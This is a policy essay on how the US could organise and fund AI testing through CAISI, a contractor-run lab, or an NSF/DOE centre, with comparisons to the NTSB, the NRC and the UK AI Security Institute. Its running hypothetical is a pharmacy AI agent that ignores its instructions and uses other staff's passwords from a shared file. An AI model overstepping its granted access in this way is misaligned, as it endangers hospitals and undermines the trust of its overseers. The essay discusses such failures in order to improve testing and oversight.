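How far the pharmacy case got would depend on CAISI's budget. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it. About $52 million would pay for expertise and for building tests, running them and sharing the results. The rest would pay for support staff, overheads, contractors and computing. With $26 million, the Institute for Progress estimates, CAISI could run basic evaluations but could not work AI incidents into industry standards. The pharmacy case might then produce a test report but no guidance.

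Congress is unlikely to provide $84 million soon. Transformer reports that some lawmakers tried to raise the amount in the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a procedural rule held them to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. CAISI could bring in a little more by selling services to other agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, could pay it to test an AI agent that VA hospitals use. The Institute for Progress considers such purchases a stopgap.

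Even a well-funded CAISI might drop the pharmacy's case, because its mandate focuses on threats to national security. It will have to postpone the case when a company releases a new model that might help someone make a pathogen. The AI Action Plan calls for a centre where operators of critical infrastructure would share information about AI-enabled attacks and vulnerabilities, but the pharmacy's report might not fit there either, since nobody attacked the pharmacy. Congress could reduce the risk of CAISI dropping such cases by reserving part of its budget for reliability.

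### Attaching a contractor-run laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a National AI Laboratory, which could keep a team on the password problem for three years while colleagues tested new models. The laboratory would also help update procurement guidelines for federal agencies, so its findings could reach buyers.

The Federation's memo cites NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages. NASA sets the strategic goals, and the laboratory carries out missions and may propose its own. An AI laboratory with this freedom could notice agents from two developers using passwords that weren't theirs and propose a study that nobody at the Commerce Department had thought of.

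The weak point is CAISI's oversight of the laboratory, which could be too tight or too loose. According to the memo, DOE tightened its oversight of contractor-run laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, which led to complaints of micromanagement. If CAISI had to approve every study, the laboratory would lose the flexibility that justified creating it. If CAISI read only an annual report, it might not learn about the passwords until hundreds more hospitals had bought the agent. The contract could address both problems by letting the laboratory start small studies without approval and requiring it to report certain failures within days.

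The memo says Commerce must also clearly separate the new laboratory's scope from that of the contractor-run cybersecurity centre NIST already sponsors. The pharmacy case could belong to either, since it involves both a security problem, a password in a shared file, and an AI problem, an agent that ignores its instructions. Each centre might reasonably leave the case to the other.

### Creating a research centre under NSF or DOE

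In this arrangement, a separate centre would develop and publish methods, and CAISI would apply them to closed models. Under NSF, the centre could fund several universities at once. One group might study how training rewards produce the behaviour, while another builds simulated hospitals with many opportunities to take shortcuts. DOE could offer larger computers and secure buildings, but it would have less reason to study pharmacy applications.

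Better methods could save CAISI a lot of work. If the centre found a way to generate orders on which the agent borrows a password one time in 20, CAISI could reproduce the failure with about 60 orders instead of the 1,500 it needed before. It would still need ordinary orders to measure how often the failure would occur in hospitals.

The handover could fail in either direction. CAISI might see the failure in an unreleased model and be unable to tell the centre, because its agreement with the developer keeps the details confidential. Or the centre might publish a good method that CAISI's staff never get round to using. The two bodies would need a written agreement requiring CAISI to turn each important failure into a generic test that names no company, and to say within a fixed time whether it will adopt a method the centre recommends. AI Forge, the research programme that DARPA runs with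 NSF and CAISI, is a chance to try such an agreement before anyone builds a new centre.

### Moving CAISI out of NIST

The Great American AI Act draft would take CAISI out of NIST but leave it in the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have also discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War (the administration's name for Defense) or State, though the publication expects no move soon.

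A move within Commerce would let CAISI report more directly to the Secretary but change little else. The Defense Department knows how the military uses AI and would care a great deal about an agent that took passwords on a warship, but it might be slow to warn civilian hospitals. The State Department could help foreign governments agree on common tests, but it has even less to do with civilian hospitals than the Defense Department does. An independent agency could warn buyers without asking any department, but it would need its own lawyers, secure computers and legal power to sign research agreements.

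All of these moves would weaken CAISI's link with NIST's measurement scientists and standards writers. NIST would still write the general guidance on testing AI, but the people who had seen the agent fail would work elsewhere.

The White House may already be making a version of this move without legislation. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of 12 October 2026 that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce.

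Officials that close to the president could send every department a warning about the pharmacy agent within a day, or withhold it without the hospitals ever knowing.

### Is it wasteful to have two teams?

CAISI's work already overlaps with that of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and a new centre could easily add a third team with its own tests and vocabulary.

But rare failures are a good reason to have a second team test the same agent. If two teams each run 1,500 orders, each can expect about three failures, yet there is a one in ten chance that at least one team sees none. Working alone, that team might declare the agent safe. If the teams pool their 3,000 orders, the chance of missing the failure altogether is only about 0.2%.

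This works only if the teams prepare their tests differently. If both use the same simulated hospital, and its designer forgot to include a shared file with a password in it, both will find a failure rate of zero. Their agreement would do harm by making everyone more confident in that result. It would be better for one team to replay real orders while the other invents situations in which breaking a rule is convenient.

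Secure buildings and agreements with companies, however, are expensive or slow to set up, and a second set adds little. So the government could sensibly pay for two sets of tests run on the same machines.

### Open research and confidential models

Academic researchers want to publish, while companies lend unreleased models on the understanding that nobody reveals how the models work. An organization that did both academic research and work on unreleased models would need some staff who can talk about their results and others who can't.

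The Federation's laboratory memo makes a fair case for openness. It notes that many leading industry researchers have been seeking university posts, despite much lower pay, because they want more freedom. A centre that publishes its work could attract people who would not join a secretive testing office.

However, the cause of a failure may be confidential, such as how the developer rewarded the model during training. University researchers could train an open-weight model to finish tasks by any means and show that it learns to use other people's passwords. This would be useful, but it would not prove that the pharmacy's closed model learned the behaviour in the same way.

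Temporary postings could help, and agencies can already borrow university staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The Institute for Progress suggests using the Act to expand CAISI temporarily. A researcher who had found the likely cause of a fault in an open model could spend six months at CAISI checking it on the developer's closed model, then publish the method but not the developer's secrets. The developer should get some time to fix the fault before publication, but with a deadline so that it can't delay publication indefinitely.

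### Voluntary access and the power to compel

Companies give CAISI their models partly because it can't punish them. If a bad result could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would want to approve everything its engineers told the testers. OpenAI seems to value the present relationship, and has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

Companies may not stay willing to cooperate, however. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers expect voluntary sharing to become less adequate as companies lose more by being transparent. A developer about to sell its agent to 50 hospitals has little to gain from a test of 12,500 orders. It could refuse the test or give CAISI only three days of access.

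Egan and colleagues want the White House science office to work with CAISI on a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, for use if the voluntary system fails. They also recommend better legal protection for whistleblowers, who could reveal failures that companies had decided not to report. Companies might cooperate voluntarily to avoid triggering the compulsory rules. Congress would have to define the trigger in advance, for example as a refusal to hand over an agent's logs within 30 days of a serious incident. If officials could decide case by case, a well-connected company might never be subject to the rules.

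CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day they are to announce a process for controls to ensure that models don't access systems "in unexpected ways", as the pharmacy agent did. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor might find the password problem before CAISI does. But the accord is voluntary and the developer hires the auditor, so the hospitals might not hear about the problem.

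Federal buyers could fix that without a new regulator. GSA could require developers, as a condition of sale, to disclose any case in which their agent exceeded its permissions. This would apply only to companies that want to sell to the government, but those are the companies whose failures federal hospitals need to know about.

### Pay and secrecy

In its estimate for a larger CAISI, the Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, the top of the ordinary civil service scale at the time. With benefits and other costs, each employee would cost about $350,000 a year. Senior staff would need higher salaries, under special pay rules. A contractor could pay more without such rules, which is the best argument for a separate laboratory.

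Higher pay would not remove conflicts of interest, though. The laboratory memo mentions that some top researchers hold shares in AI companies, which complicates government employment. Someone with $5 million in a developer's shares should not judge that developer's agent, whoever employs them. A contractor-run laboratory would need conflict-of-interest rules about as strict as the government's, and would lose some recruits as a result.

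Testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon requires classified information, unlike the pharmacy case, so it does not suit open research. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop such tests with DOE or the Department of Homeland Security.

If all AI testing were secret, ordinary failures would probably get less attention. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration's recent appointments frame model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Consumer and security concerns can overlap, since an agent that takes passwords in a pharmacy might do the same at a power company. That overlap justifies investigating the pharmacy case quickly, but not classifying it, because power companies also need the warning.

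### Can a body that promotes an industry judge it?

The Commerce Department exists to help American business, and DOE has staked its Genesis Mission on AI. Congress faced similar conflicts twice in 1974.

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In public hearings that began in 1972, scientists and engineers from its own laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work as well as the commission assumed. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave licensing to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and weapons work to an agency that later became part of DOE.

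The new regulator also got a research office so that it would not have to rely on the promoters for evidence, but it has continued to commission work from DOE's laboratories. This suggests that independent testers of AI could still share computers and specialists with a department that promotes the technology.

The precedent fits AI badly in two ways. First, Congress was taking the power to license reactors away from those who promoted them, and CAISI has no licensing power. Leaving Commerce would also move CAISI further from the department that issued the export controls on Anthropic's models, which might reduce what influence it has. Second, the government knew reactors well because it had paid for much of their development, whereas most knowledge of frontier models is inside the companies.

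A separate regulator can also be too strict. The nuclear industry has long complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes reactors too slow and expensive to build. In 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is closer to CAISI, since it investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate. When it opened in 1967, it depended on the Department of Transportation for money and administrative support. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulated and promoted flying, and the board might have to expose that agency's mistakes. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 made the board a separate agency from 1975.

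One case shows the value and limits of such a board. In 1972 a cargo door came off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the door. The Federal Aviation Administration let the manufacturer handle the repairs without a binding order. In March 1974 the door of another DC-10, which had not received all the changes, came off near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The board's advice had been right, but it was not binding. The 1974 law did not make such advice binding, but it required the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation within 90 days.

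A similar rule would suit CAISI under any of the four arrangements. If CAISI warned federal hospitals about the pharmacy agent, the Department of Veterans Affairs would have to state publicly what it planned to do. The Federation's CAISI+ memo cites the board as a model for incident reporting and subpoenas, and Egan and colleagues also call for a way to review AI incidents.

But AI failures are harder to investigate than plane crashes. Everyone notices a crash, the wreckage stays put, and airliners carry recorders. At the pharmacy, the drugs arrived and nobody noticed anything wrong. By the time an investigator came, the developer might have replaced the model and the hospital might have deleted its logs. A year-long inquiry is still useful for an aircraft type that flies for decades, but an AI model may be obsolete by the time it ends. CAISI's main job is also the equivalent of testing new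 aircraft before they fly, which the board doesn't do. The board is therefore a good model for a small incident unit, but a poor one for CAISI as a whole.

Legal independence is also less secure than it appears. President Trump removed board member Alvin Brown in May 2025, before Brown's term ended.

Some agencies manage without separation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards, according to the Associated Press. Readers can compare the results themselves. Cars are easier to test than unreleased AI models because the government can get them without the manufacturer's help, but it can also get open-weight models and AI products already on sale without the developer's help. For those, a duty to publish would probably protect CAISI's findings better than moving CAISI elsewhere.

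### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute both tests models and funds outside research, so it is the closest existing test of the first arrangement. It also has a much larger budget than CAISI. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and says it received £240 million from the government in 2025. The Associated Press calculates that CAISI's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much as CAISI. The ratios differ because Transformer includes CAISI's loan and so starts from $15 million, but both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. That is close to what the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs.

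The gap is growing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October. The yearly increase depends on how many years the money must cover.

The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Transformer reports that the institute's total staff is more than three times the size of CAISI's. The institute describes itself as a start-up within government, with substantial computing power and priority access to leading models. Its hiring weakens the claim that only a contractor can compete for AI researchers, though it does not show that the American civil service could do as well under its current rules.

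Its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. Another programme made 20 seed grants, totalling about £4 million, for research on what happens when organizations such as hospitals and energy networks come to depend on AI (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*).

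The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two questions for Alignment Project researchers, and both apply to the pharmacy. The first is how to stop an AI system from taking dangerous actions even when it tries to, for example by keeping other departments' passwords out of its reach. The second is how to design a system that doesn't try to take such actions. The programme is about risks to collective security, so it would not fund a study of one hospital's bandage orders, but it could well fund research on why agents ignore their limits.

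The combined structure helps at the point where an American case might be dropped. Alignment Project researchers can get support from the AI Security Institute's own alignment team, which works beside its testers. Researchers in the Challenge Fund, another of the institute's schemes, must attend regular progress meetings with the institute. NSF grant holders have no such contact with CAISI.

There is some evidence that the British institute's tests make a difference. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute discovered and none that CAISI did. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publish, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also cannot separate the effect of having one body from that of having six or eight times the money.

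The British institute also has conflicts of interest like those that worry critics in Washington. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services all contribute to the Alignment Project, and the institute tests models from some of these companies. The money goes to outside researchers, which reduces the problem, but the institute still has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies if it hopes for further contributions. It also developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which promotes British AI. If the institute's findings are as candid as they appear, a testing body can do honest work inside a department that promotes the industry, at least while ministers want it to.

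The British grants are also not guaranteed from year to year. The institute said it was unlikely to run a similar round of the Alignment Project in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Research on the causes of failure needs several years of support, and a body that must also test every new model will be tempted to put the testing first.

The British government has recently set aside money for cases like the pharmacy's. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the October budget includes £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. If the unit is separate from the AI Security Institute, Britain will also have to decide which body refers failures to the other.
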